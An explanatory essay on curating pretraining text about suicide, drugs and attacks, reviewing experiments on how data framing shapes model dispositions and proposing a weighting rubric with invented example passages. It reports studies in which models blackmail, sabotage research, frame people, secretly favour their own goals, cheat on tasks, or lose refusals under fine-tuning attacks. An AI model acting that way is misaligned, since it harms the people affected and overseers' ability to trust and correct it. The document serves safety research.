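Most edits appear immediately, so a bad passage may be visible until somebody removes it. This is usually a brief problem for readers, but a pretraining corpus contains the article as it stood on one day. If a vandal added instructions an hour before the copy was made, the corpus keeps them and doesn't show that an editor later removed them or why.

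## What models learn from text about harmful subjects

A language model trained on an encyclopedia article about a poison might gain knowledge, such as how the poison affects the body. It might also acquire a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing to help somebody use the poison. An editorial norm written for human readers is useful in training only if the feature of the text it controls affects the model's knowledge or dispositions.

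Researchers can test this more directly than they can test the effects of newspapers, because they can train several models on corpora that differ in one respect and compare the results. Most of the models in these experiments are small by current standards, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because every training run is expensive. A base model is one that has only been through pretraining. Developers usually then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and comparisons of answers. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller set of text.

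### Stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The corpora differed mainly in their text about AI. The first was ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove about 9 per cent of documents, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, and replaced them with other pages. The last two combined ordinary web text with machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves badly in one corpus and well in the other. These documents took the form of news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction, and gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

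The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning it conflicts with what the people responsible for the AI want. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect carried over to them.

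| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, held-out situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Negative stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive stories added | 9% | 6% |

Positive stories had a far larger effect than filtering, and the effect extended to the held-out questions. Negative stories had a small effect on the covered situations and none on the others. A model that answered at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so indecision may partly explain the 45 and 51 per cent, but it can't explain the 9 per cent.

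The experiment has some weaknesses. Each corpus got only one training run, and the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so a general habit of picking the more responsible-sounding answer would help on both. The positive stories also reduced general ability. After post-training, the model trained on them averaged 45 per cent on seven tests, compared with 49 per cent for the ordinary model.

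All four models went through identical post-training. When the researchers then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given positive stories chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 34 per cent. The model given negative stories had been the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour early in training may make it easier to train away later. Timing seems to matter, because some models that received negative stories only near the end of training were still worse after post-training.

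The positive documents resemble the recovery stories behind the Papageno effect. In many of them, the AI considers the harmful action and decides against it, much as the person in a recovery story considers suicide and finds another way to cope. The filtered model was trained on hardly any text in which an AI faces such a choice.

In people, the evidence that some coverage does harm is stronger than the evidence that recovery stories help, and the measured benefit of those stories is small. In these models, however, the helpful stories had a much larger effect than the harmful ones. One possible reason is that the web already contains so many stories about hostile machines that another 1 per cent adds little.

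Tice and colleagues tested only text about AI, which also limits how far any harm rubric can rely on the comparison. They addressed the model as an AI assistant, and the stories were about AI assistants, so the model had an obvious character to imitate. A story about a nurse who recovers from heroin addiction offers no such character. It might still affect how a model talks to people about heroin, but that is an inference the study did not test.

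### Reasons as well as actions

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, came closer to isolating what makes such examples work. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and tested them in fictional scenarios where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal. Before this fine-tuning, the model took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time on average.

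They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant in a very similar scenario did not take the harmful option. This lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then produced new transcripts in which the assistant also behaved well but discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. The results were similar when the two sets had the same number of transcripts, so size does not explain the difference.

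Because the action was the same in both sets, this is good evidence that the accompanying reasons matter. But the researchers got the second set by adding instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, which may also have improved the answers in ways other than the reasons given.

A set of 3 million tokens, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. This step cut the misalignment rate from 19 per cent to about 1 per cent. All of these examples recommended or showed decent conduct, so a classifier that checked only whether the assistant behaved well would have missed the difference.

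Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, in a format much like pretraining text. With a large, well-constructed set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers. Many of the stories showed an AI calmly handling an awkward conversation, with narration of its thoughts, and had nothing to do with blackmail. The researchers don't know whether the narration matters or whether any story about a kind, ethical AI would work as well. Nearly all of this text was again about AI, and the company tested its own models with its own scenarios.

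### Removing harmful pages or rewriting them

Maini and colleagues' work is more relevant to drugs and violence because it used harmful text from the general web. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a corpus and gave each model the same post-training, including examples of refusing harmful requests. After this, nearly all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training even though the problems are harmless. The attack success rate below is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with after this fine-tuning.

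| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The above, plus recontextualised pages | 33.6% |
| The above, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The above, plus "moral education" texts | 20.0% |
| The above, plus harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues found that training a model only on the safest pages made it less safe. They explain that a model with no experience of unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. But the safest pages were those that scored 0 on their 0-to-5 rubric, which excludes even brief mentions of alcohol, self-harm or crime, so the filter removed responsible reporting along with promotion. The result is evidence against filtering by subject, but it does not show what would happen if a developer removed pages that promote harm and kept pages that report on it.

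Adding recontextualised pages reduced attack success by about 10 points compared with the safest pages alone, but by only 5 points compared with unaltered web text. The second comparison is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to rewrite harmful pages or leave them as they are, but the two corpora differed in more than framing. A small language model had turned the pages into lectures, podcasts and conversations, and probably dropped some details. The unaltered corpus also included the most harmful pages, which the recontextualised set left out.

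The refusal dialogues made a bigger difference than their content might suggest because they closely resemble the test, in which a user asks for something harmful and a good model declines. The moral education texts, which recast the dialogues as articles explaining why an act is wrong, are less like the test but cut the rate by another 5 points. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding about reasons, although adding more helpful text of any kind might have had some effect.

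The last row also involves a search while the finished model is writing an answer. The program generates several continuations and at each step discards the half most likely to lead to a harmfulness tag. The improvement from 20 to 8 per cent therefore comes from the tagged training text and this search together. Introducing the tags only in fine-tuning left attack success at about 30 per cent, so learning the tag's meaning during pretraining seems important.

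A model can also become safer by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics and found no loss of helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the modest effects from over-refusal they mention in their introduction.

Much the same group followed this up in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), again training 1.7-billion-parameter models, this time on 600 billion tokens. One model trained on the rewritten pages and refusals from the beginning. Two others trained only on safe pages for the first 20 or 60 per cent of training before the rewritten pages and refusals were introduced, and a fourth trained only on safe pages throughout. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe, and the two that switched partway through were the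 safest. The tag-based search worked best when the tags were present from the beginning.

The model trained only on safe pages also seems to have learned less. It answered 6.0 per cent of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model that had the rewritten material throughout. Introducing that material early made models slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests, but slightly more likely to do so when the tag-based search was used. The models were also trained on different amounts of rewritten text, so timing may not be the only explanation for the differences, although the safest models were not the ones trained on the most.

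### Why some toxic text can help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the *LittleLearner* team) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the corpus, and the team trained each version twice. The table gives toxicity scores from one of their two tests, on a scale of 0 to 100 where lower is better.

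| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41 | 50 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39 | 38 |
| Preference training | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but they also made its toxicity easier to remove. This second effect was largest with steering. A model turns each word it processes into a long list of internal numbers, and researchers can look for a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to toxicity. Steering shifts the numbers away from that direction while the model writes.

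This works badly if the direction also represents another concept. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some concepts must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept *i* as the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*, where each *v* is a direction of length 1. Entanglement ranges from 0, for a concept with a direction to itself, to 1, for a concept that completely shares its direction with another. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature's entanglement started high and fell as the researchers added examples of it. They think toxicity behaves the same way, so suppressing it in a model trained on very little toxic text would damage other things.

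Tests on the larger models give this explanation some direct support. Simple classifiers reading a model's internal activations could tell toxic from harmless text about one percentage point better, on average, when the model's training data included 4chan. That is a small difference on which to base the whole explanation.

The practical benefit also has limits. Toxicity after steering rose again when the share of 4chan data exceeded 10 per cent, and strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. In a separate test with 200 adversarial prompts, the attack success rate under strong steering was 38.5 per cent with the added posts and 46 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Mendu and colleagues found that C4 itself contains some toxic pages.

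The experiment does not show which kind of text a model needs. 4chan posts are abusive in the writer's own voice. News reports and academic articles that quote abuse and criticise it might teach the same concept without making the base model more toxic, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Their result is a reason to keep some text about a harmful subject, but it does not justify choosing text that promotes the subject over text that reports on it.

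### Facts and dispositions

Filtering has worked much better when the aim is to keep a model from learning particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing from the training data specialised biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid handling dangerous material, they tested the models' knowledge of related but fairly harmless topics. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a specialist blocklist, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

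On questions where the model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The effect also lasted through deliberate attempts to undo it, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use the missing facts to answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing them.

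A crude blocklist is a poor way to find harmful framing, but this one removed facts well, probably because a fact's framing has little effect on whether a model learns it. The passage condemning bicycle theft at Canal Street station reveals the camera's blind spot just as surely as an admiring one would.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked, whereas Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues had found that removing harmful text could backfire. When O'Brien's group tested Maini and colleagues' released models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones. They conjecture that filtering affects knowledge and dispositions differently. Scientific facts are precise and appear in a small subset of documents, so a developer can find and remove most of them. Being abusive or going along with a harmful request takes no precise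 knowledge, so removing some examples won't prevent it, and a model may need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it.

They put this forward as speculation and didn't test both halves in one experiment, but the two studies are unusually easy to compare because Tice and colleagues based their ordinary model on O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered one. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut misaligned choices by four-fifths. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with false biology to obscure the real facts, but this didn't suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores. So in similar models, adding text worked better than removing it for changing a disposition, but worse for preventing knowledge.

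Removing text can also affect a model's disposition. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent, though adding good examples reduced them much more.

### The same content in a different frame

The experiments described so far changed both the content and the framing of the text, but a few others keep the content nearly fixed. These build on the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. In the standard example, a model trained to supply code with hidden security flaws may also express hostility to humans.

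Betley and colleagues found that the wider misbehaviour did not appear if the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for educational purposes. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) re-examined models trained this way and found that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the same code without the educational context. This is probably the clearest evidence that framing can affect a disposition without affecting an ability, and it fits O'Brien and colleagues' conjecture well.

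The protection is incomplete. Telling such a model "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought back some misaligned answers, although that sentence contains no request for them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same problem in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions but gave more on some questions when the prompt resembled the educational training examples. The older GPT-4o did not show a comparable increase. A good frame may therefore limit a bad disposition to certain contexts rather than prevent it, and a test that uses only ordinary questions would miss this.

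Condemnation can even backfire. If a corpus always presents an act as the mark of a villain, a model that learns to do the act may take on the rest of the villain's character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic of models that had learned to cheat on tasks to get a high score and had then become misaligned more widely. Training on documents that broke the association between this cheating and bad behaviour in general eliminated the wider misalignment. The study was about cheating on tasks, so it doesn't show that web pages should be relaxed about violence, but it does suggest that harsher condemnation isn't always better for a model.

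Labeling documents takes less work than other kinds of framing. Li and colleagues compared their method with an older one that labels each training document as toxic or non-toxic in a sentence placed before it, then starts the finished model's prompt with the non-toxic label. The older method reduced toxicity from 41 to 19 on one test but only from 31 to 30 on the other, so a one-line label is not a dependable substitute for context.

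*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the effect of framing without training any models. It placed eight pieces of harmful advice in a prompt, either as the assistant's own earlier replies to users or as documents from a third party. The advice was worded identically in both versions, but the rate of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when it appeared as the assistant's replies. The difference between the versions closely resembles the one between a person who makes an insulting remark and a journalist who quotes it. The result shows that models can respond to this distinction when they read a prompt. The experiment did not test whether they respond to it equally well in pretraining, where they see each page once or a few times among billions.

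### Filtering words instead of pages

An editor who thinks a story gives too much detail usually cuts a sentence and keeps the story. Until recently, filters for pretraining text mostly kept or removed whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and aimed to remove it while keeping knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

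A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. The researchers either let the model read these tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never saw them. Replacing the tokens reduced medical knowledge more. The largest model trained this way was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents was only equivalent to using about one-thirtieth of the computing power. In a comparison of smaller models, filtering tokens also did less damage to knowledge of biology than filtering documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

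The method may also make refusals easier to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the model trained on text with placeholders refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

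This seems to contradict the finding that models need toxic text to learn to avoid it. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the two tasks are different. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect words that were rare or absent in its training text. Toxic remarks are mostly made of ordinary words, so a model has to learn how people use those words to hurt someone. Consistent with this, the filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, because both were unfamiliar. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one dangerous subject and refuse another could have the same problem.

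Token filtering resembles an editor's cuts, but this classifier was much less selective than an editor. It marked medical words whether or not they were dangerous, so a news item about an outbreak could lose the name of the disease as well as any technical detail. WHO's narrower advice on suicide would have journalists remove the description of the method and keep the death, the circumstances and the sources of help. A token filter could do this only if its training labels distinguished the method from the rest of the story, but Rathi and Radford's labels separate only one subject from another.

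## Which editorial norms transfer to a scoring rubric

Before developers can build a filter that cuts the method from a report of a death and keeps the rest, they have to define what counts as a method. Editors have been writing rules of this kind for decades, and some could go into a rubric almost unchanged. Others concern the front page, the reporter or the helpline number at the end of the story, and these would have to be rewritten for a corpus or left out.

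### Four traditions compared

| | Suicide reporting | Terrorism and mass shootings | Harm-reduction writing on drugs | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Prevent imitation | Deny attackers publicity and limit the spread of their ideas | Make drug use less dangerous | Summarise published knowledge |
| Assumed reader | Anyone, including a few people in crisis | The public, including victims' families and possible attackers | An adult who has decided to take a drug | Anyone, for any reason |
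| Rule on detail | Leave out the method and the place | Leave out operational detail; limit the attacker's name and manifesto | Include amounts, timing and interactions | Describe without instructing; leave out most doses |
| Rule on tone | Nothing sensational or romantic | No glorification; guides disagree about neutral wording | No lecturing | Neutral |
| Required context | Several causes, sources of help, stories of coping | Victims' lives; the attacker's background, treated consistently | Dangers, bad experiences, what to do in an emergency | Each view in proportion to its place in reliable sources |
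| Strength of evidence | Good that celebrity coverage raises deaths; weak that guidelines lower them | Mixed on contagion; almost nothing on wording | Mostly surveys of what people say they do | Nobody seems to have measured the effect on readers |

The traditions differ most on how much detail to include, largely because their editors have different readers in mind. A model in training is not one of those readers, so the danger of a detail depends on what somebody could later learn from the finished model. That varies with the subject and with how many other pages contain the same detail.

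The last row can't supply the weights for a rubric either. The rule with the best evidence is to leave out the method, and the evidence is that people have copied methods they read about. A model trained on a description of a method learns a fact, which is a different problem and needs a different remedy.

### Norms that carry over

The ban on glorification carries over most easily. WHO, the guides on mass shootings and Wikipedia's neutrality policy all rule it out, and a rater can usually see glorification in the text. Erowid is a partial exception, because it keeps some reports that celebrate dangerous behaviour for what they reveal about the drug. A developer might want to keep such reports too, but would need a field for stance, separate from the field for detail, to identify them.

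WHO objects to single-cause explanations partly because a reader with the same problem may identify with the person who died. That reason doesn't apply to a model, but a model trained on thousands of stories that explain a death entirely by a break-up may well repeat that explanation to someone who has just been through a break-up.

Accuracy matters in all four traditions, but a rater can check only part of it. A rater can see whether the writer gives a source for a claim, but judging whether a claim about a drug is true takes outside knowledge, and a small classifier has little. WHO advises leaving out myths even when correcting them, based on how people remember. That reasoning may not apply to models, so a rubric should probably count only falsehoods that the writer endorses.

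Attribution transfers to a scoring rubric as a question about who is speaking. The BBC's preference for neutral wording and SAVE's preference for condemnation don't transfer, so the choice between "gunmen" and "terrorists" shouldn't affect the stance score.

The norms on describing people also transfer, at least in outline. A rater can see whether a text presents an attacker as a hero or treats a person with an addiction with contempt. Individual phrases such as "committed suicide" should get little weight.

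### Prominence and repetition across a corpus

A newspaper shows how important a story is by where it places it and how often it returns to it. Developers usually extract only the main text of a page, which loses the story's position, though the repetition survives as copies. *Merlin* (2026), in a review of earlier work, gives exact-duplication rates of 18.6 per cent for RealNews, a collection of news articles, and 6.7 per cent for C4. Many newspapers reprint agency stories, so the stories that editors considered most important are probably among the most copied.

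According to the same review, a model's memorisation of a text grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so cutting a story from 100 copies to 10 reduces memorisation about as much as cutting it from 10 to 1. Near-copies add about 0.8 times as much as exact copies, so a newspaper that rewrites the first paragraph of an agency story adds almost as much as one that prints it unchanged. *FictionalQA* (2025) adds that larger models memorise more and can need fewer repetitions to do so. These findings concern text that a model can reproduce. They don't show that repetition leads a model to treat an act as normal, which is the effect WHO fears it has on readers.

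Most developers remove copies before training. A common method, MinHash, computes a short signature for each page, groups pages with similar signatures and keeps one page from each group. This would satisfy WHO's rule against undue repetition, but some developers then put the repetition back. *FineWeb2* (2025), a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, recorded how many copies each page had and how often its quality filters rejected pages with that many copies. Pages whose number of copies had the lowest rejection rate got a weight of 10, meaning that they should appear ten times. Pages whose number of copies had an above-average rejection rate got a weight of 1, and the rest fell in between. Pages with no copies and pages with the most copies both had high rejection rates. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese corpus, uses a simpler rule that raises the weight with the number of copies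 and caps it for very large groups, which tend to be spam.

Under either rule, a lurid story that forty newspapers reprinted could get a high weight. Suppose it gets 8, and a careful report that only one paper printed gets 1. If a rubric then multiplied the lurid story's weight by 0.25 and the careful report's by 1.75, the lurid story would still appear more often, at 2 against 1.75. For dangerous subjects, it would be safer to set the copy-based weight to 1 so that the framing determines the final weight.

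A developer can also choose which near-copy of a page to keep. The software behind both corpora picks one at random by default. Copies of an agency story may differ in ways that matter to a suicide-prevention editor. For example, three out of forty newspapers may have cut the description of the method. Keeping one of those three versions takes little extra work once the pages have scores.

MinHash won't help with a thousand separately written articles about one attack, each of which names the attacker once, as No Notoriety's limit allows. Comparing meanings rather than wording could group them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such a method to remove repetitive pages from *CuraWeb*, a 2-trillion-token corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, but 28 per cent of the matches in the most similar band were still wrong after their improvements. Deleting articles on that basis would be rash,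 but a developer could use the groups to cap an event's total weight. With a cap of 50, each of the thousand articles would have a 5 per cent chance of inclusion, and the facts would still appear about 50 times in the training data.

Norms about balance can work in a similar way. The UNESCO training manual criticizes coverage for giving attacks in the West far more attention than attacks elsewhere. Idahl and colleagues' annotations record which regions and countries a page concerns, so a developer could compare each region's share of the coverage with its share of the victims and adjust the weights. A classifier that scores one page at a time could not make this comparison.

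Developers should limit how much they raise the weight of good pages. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which repeating a small fraction of the training data made models worse at predicting new text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeated mathematics could largely replace fresh mathematics, but models got worse at code and medicine as repeated text replaced fresh text. Medical text is the closest of the three to writing about drugs and suicide, so giving good pages many times their normal weight looks unwise.

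### Norms that don't transfer

Many editorial rules concern how journalists behave, such as WHO's advice on interviewing bereaved children and looking after staff, or the Jed Foundation's advice on live press events. Scoring a page years later can't protect a child or a reporter, and the text rarely shows whether anyone followed the rule. Rules about timing also lose their purpose, because a model isn't trained on an article during the weeks when imitation is most likely.

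Articles print crisis line numbers for readers who may need them that night, a reason that doesn't apply to training a model. Numbers also go out of date. If memorisation grows with the number of copies, a model may reproduce a number printed under thousands of old articles after the line has closed. A developer who wants a model to direct people to help should supply current numbers later, in post-training or through a search tool. Pretraining text can show somebody getting help and describe what the help consists of, and a rubric can reward that.

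### A rubric with seven fields

The rubric below is an untested illustration. Each of its fields has to support a concrete filtering decision, a rule Idahl and colleagues also used to choose their 18 properties.

| Field | Scale |
| --- | --- |
| Subject | A label such as suicide, drugs, attacks, ordinary weapons or mass-casualty weapons. It earns no points. |
| Actionable detail | 0: none. 1: a general description. 2: particulars a reader could use, with essential gaps. 3: enough to act on. |
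| Stance towards the harm | 0: promotes or celebrates it. 0.5: mixed or unclear. 1: reports it, explains it, opposes it or helps people avoid it. |
| Causes and consequences | −1: makes light of the harm, or blames a single cause without support. 0: says little. +1: explains how the harm comes about or what it does to people. |
| Protective context | −1: dismisses precautions or help. 0: none, or only a standard notice. +1: shows how people avoid, resist or survive the harm. |
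| Accuracy and attribution | −1: endorses a serious falsehood. 0: gives no support for its claims. +1: says where its main claims come from and contains no evident falsehood. |
| Treatment of people | −1: demeans people, or admires them for causing or courting harm. 0: describes nobody closely. +1: presents people as having lives beyond the event. |

The rater judges the writer's own stance, so a quotation counts against the page only if the writer endorses it. For mass-casualty weapons, a page also scores a 3 for detail if it contains a single fact that would remove a major obstacle for a skilled reader.

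A developer would apply the fields in this order.

1. If the subject is mass-casualty weapons and the detail is 3, remove the document, whatever its other scores.
2. In other documents, mask the words that carry level 3 detail. For suicide, also mask level 2 detail.
3. Include the document *w* times on average, where *w* = *s*(1 + *F*/4). Here *s* is the stance score and *F* is the sum of the last four fields, from −4 to 4.

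A page that reports a dangerous subject and does nothing else well or badly has *s* = 1 and *F* = 0, so it appears once, as it would in an unaltered corpus. The maximum weight is 2. Li and colleagues at Meituan used a steeper formula that raises scores to a power, so the best pages appear far more often than good ones. A steeper formula is harder to justify when the score is untested.

Stance multiplies the other fields because a text that urges people to hurt themselves should not score well, even if it is accurate and lists warning signs. The Meituan team had a similar problem with writing quality. They combined those scores with a harmonic mean, which falls steeply when any one score is very low, but added up the scores for useful content. Making every field a multiplier would be a mistake here, because a patient, sensible advice page with one false claim would then score zero, the same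 as a post that celebrates overdoses.

Masking here means the token filtering that Rathi and Radford tested. Masking even a short detail in a good page is worthwhile because models can learn from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from stray phrases in pages selected for being in English. But masking a fact on one page achieves little if the model can learn it from another, so the second rule has to cover the whole corpus, including pages that a quick search for dangerous subjects might miss.

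The stricter threshold for suicide follows WHO, and the looser one for drugs follows Erowid. Using a different source for each subject doesn't resolve the conflict between WHO and Erowid.

Without the first rule, the formula would reward the wrong document. A sober, well-sourced history of a weapons programme might show what the weapon did to its victims, explain how inspectors detect such work and include one technical passage that a hostile state could use. Its weight would be 1 × (1 + 4/4) = 2, so that dangerous passage would be among the most repeated text in the corpus. Filtering also suits this case, since O'Brien and colleagues used it to keep precise knowledge out of their models. Removing the whole document is cruder than masking the passage, but the surrounding text might reveal what was masked.

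The rule should stay narrow. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would restrict only a narrow band of biological data and leave most of it open. A page on how vaccines work or on the history of arms control would fall well outside that band.

Raters would need much more guidance than one table. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks developing a rubric of roughly 8,000 words, with examples of borderline cases. They also found that content filters on commercial models sometimes blocked the annotation of problematic documents, so people had to label those by hand. This would happen more often with a rubric for dangerous subjects.

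Cost is a smaller obstacle, because only pages on a dangerous subject need the other six fields. About one page in seven in FineWeb was on such a subject, according to Mendu and colleagues' labels. O'Brien and colleagues saved money in the same way. A keyword check cleared more than 90 per cent of their documents, leaving the rest for a classifier, and the whole process took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

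### Four passages about one drug

The four passages below are all about zellin, a sedative, and both the passages and the drug are invented. Because the subject is the same in all four, any difference in weight comes from the other fields. Words in capitals replace details that a real text might give.

The first is a news report.

> A 19-year-old student died on Saturday after taking a tablet sold as zellin at the Harwick music festival, police said. Doctors treated four other people. A laboratory found [SECOND DRUG] in the remaining tablets, but the coroner has not yet ruled on the cause of death. Amira Holt was due to start training as a midwife next month. Her sister said Amira had rung home that morning to ask about the cat. For advice about drugs, call [TELEPHONE].

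The second comes from a harm-reduction page.

> Nothing makes zellin safe, but some ways of taking it are much more dangerous than others. It can take [TIME] to work, and many people end up in hospital because they decide the first tablet was weak and take another. More than [AMOUNT] can stop your breathing, and so can a smaller amount taken with [OTHER DRUG]. If you can't wake a friend, call an ambulance and stay with them.

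The third is an encyclopedia paragraph.

> Zellin is a synthetic sedative that a Swiss laboratory first described in 1974. It slows signalling between nerve cells, which reduces anxiety. Larger amounts also reduce breathing. According to two reviews, most deaths involve a second sedative. Most European countries have controlled the drug since 1998.

The fourth is a post that glorifies harm.

> Zellin nights are the only nights worth having. I did [AMOUNT] and Danny did double. He stopped breathing for a bit, absolute legend, and he was laughing about it by breakfast. People who tell you to be careful have never lived. Boring people can call [TELEPHONE].

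| Passage | Detail | Stance (*s*) | Causes and consequences | Protective context | Accuracy | People | *F* | Weight *s*(1 + *F*/4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News report | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 1 × 1.75 = 1.75 |
| Harm-reduction page | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Encyclopedia paragraph | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Glorifying post | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 × 0.25 = 0 |

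The news report's telephone number scores 0 because it is a standard notice. The report does well on the other three fields because it names its sources, leaves the cause of death open and says something about the student besides how she died. The harm-reduction page loses a point for giving no sources, a common weakness in real writing of this kind. It gets the same weight as the encyclopedia paragraph, but their scores on individual fields differ. A developer who wanted more text on surviving an overdose could select pages with +1 for protective context.

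The harm-reduction page and the post both give an amount, so both score 2 for detail. Neither needs masking, because the subject is drugs and the detail scores below 3. The post still drops out of the corpus because of its stance multiplier. Without that multiplier, it would have had a weight of 0.25, and one in four such posts would have stayed.

### The same passages under existing schemes

| Passage | Illustrative weight | 0-to-5 prompt | Safe/Topical/Toxic | CuraWeb safety score |
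| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News report | 1.75 | 3 | Topical | 0 |
| Harm-reduction page | 1.5 | 4 or 5 | Topical or Toxic | 0 |
| Encyclopedia paragraph | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | Topical | 0 |
| Glorifying post | 0 | 5 | Toxic | 0 |

These scores come from a literal reading of the published criteria, and a model applying them might be more lenient.

Under Maini and colleagues' prompt, a brief mention of a crime scores 3, which covers the sale of tablets in the news report. The encyclopedia paragraph's score depends on whether a rater treats a drug's legal status as a reference to crime. The harm-reduction page gets the worst score of the three harmless passages. Detailed medical advice that could lead to harm scores 4 and instruction in illegal or harmful acts scores 5, and a strict rater could give either score to a page about how people take an illegal drug. Either score would turn the page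 into a refusal dialogue, which would probably lose the warning about taking a second tablet too soon.

The three-way scheme easily classifies the news report, the encyclopedia paragraph and the post. The harm-reduction page is again hard to classify, because Mendu and colleagues class addiction rehabilitation resources as Topical and "instructional content for substance abuse" as Toxic, and the page is arguably a bit of both.

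The CuraWeb safety field has only two values. A page gets 0 if it involves serious issues such as drugs, gambling or violence, and 1 if its main content has nothing to do with them. All four passages are mainly about a drug, so all four score 0. A page below the safety threshold is removed from the corpus, whatever its other scores. Li and colleagues at Meituan say that most rejected pages failed because of problems such as garbled text, so in practice the field may remove fewer serious pages than its wording suggests.

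This comparison was bound to favour the new rubric, because the same author wrote the rubric and the passages. It shows how the fields work and where the older schemes lose information. Real pages are longer and messier, and often contain several voices.

### A training comparison

Before anyone trains a model, two specialists and the labelling model should score several hundred real pages and report their agreement on each field. Stance needs the closest check because a rater who mistakes the news report for promotion cuts its weight from 1.75 to 0, while a one-point error on any of the last four fields changes it by only 0.25. This mistake is a realistic worry, since the Toronto coders disagreed over whether articles approved of suicide.

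The pilot should also look for fields that measure the same thing. In CuraWeb, the scores for writing and coherence had a correlation of 0.69. If the scores for causes and protective context are as closely correlated, adding them together would count one quality almost twice.

The training test itself needs at least five versions of one corpus.

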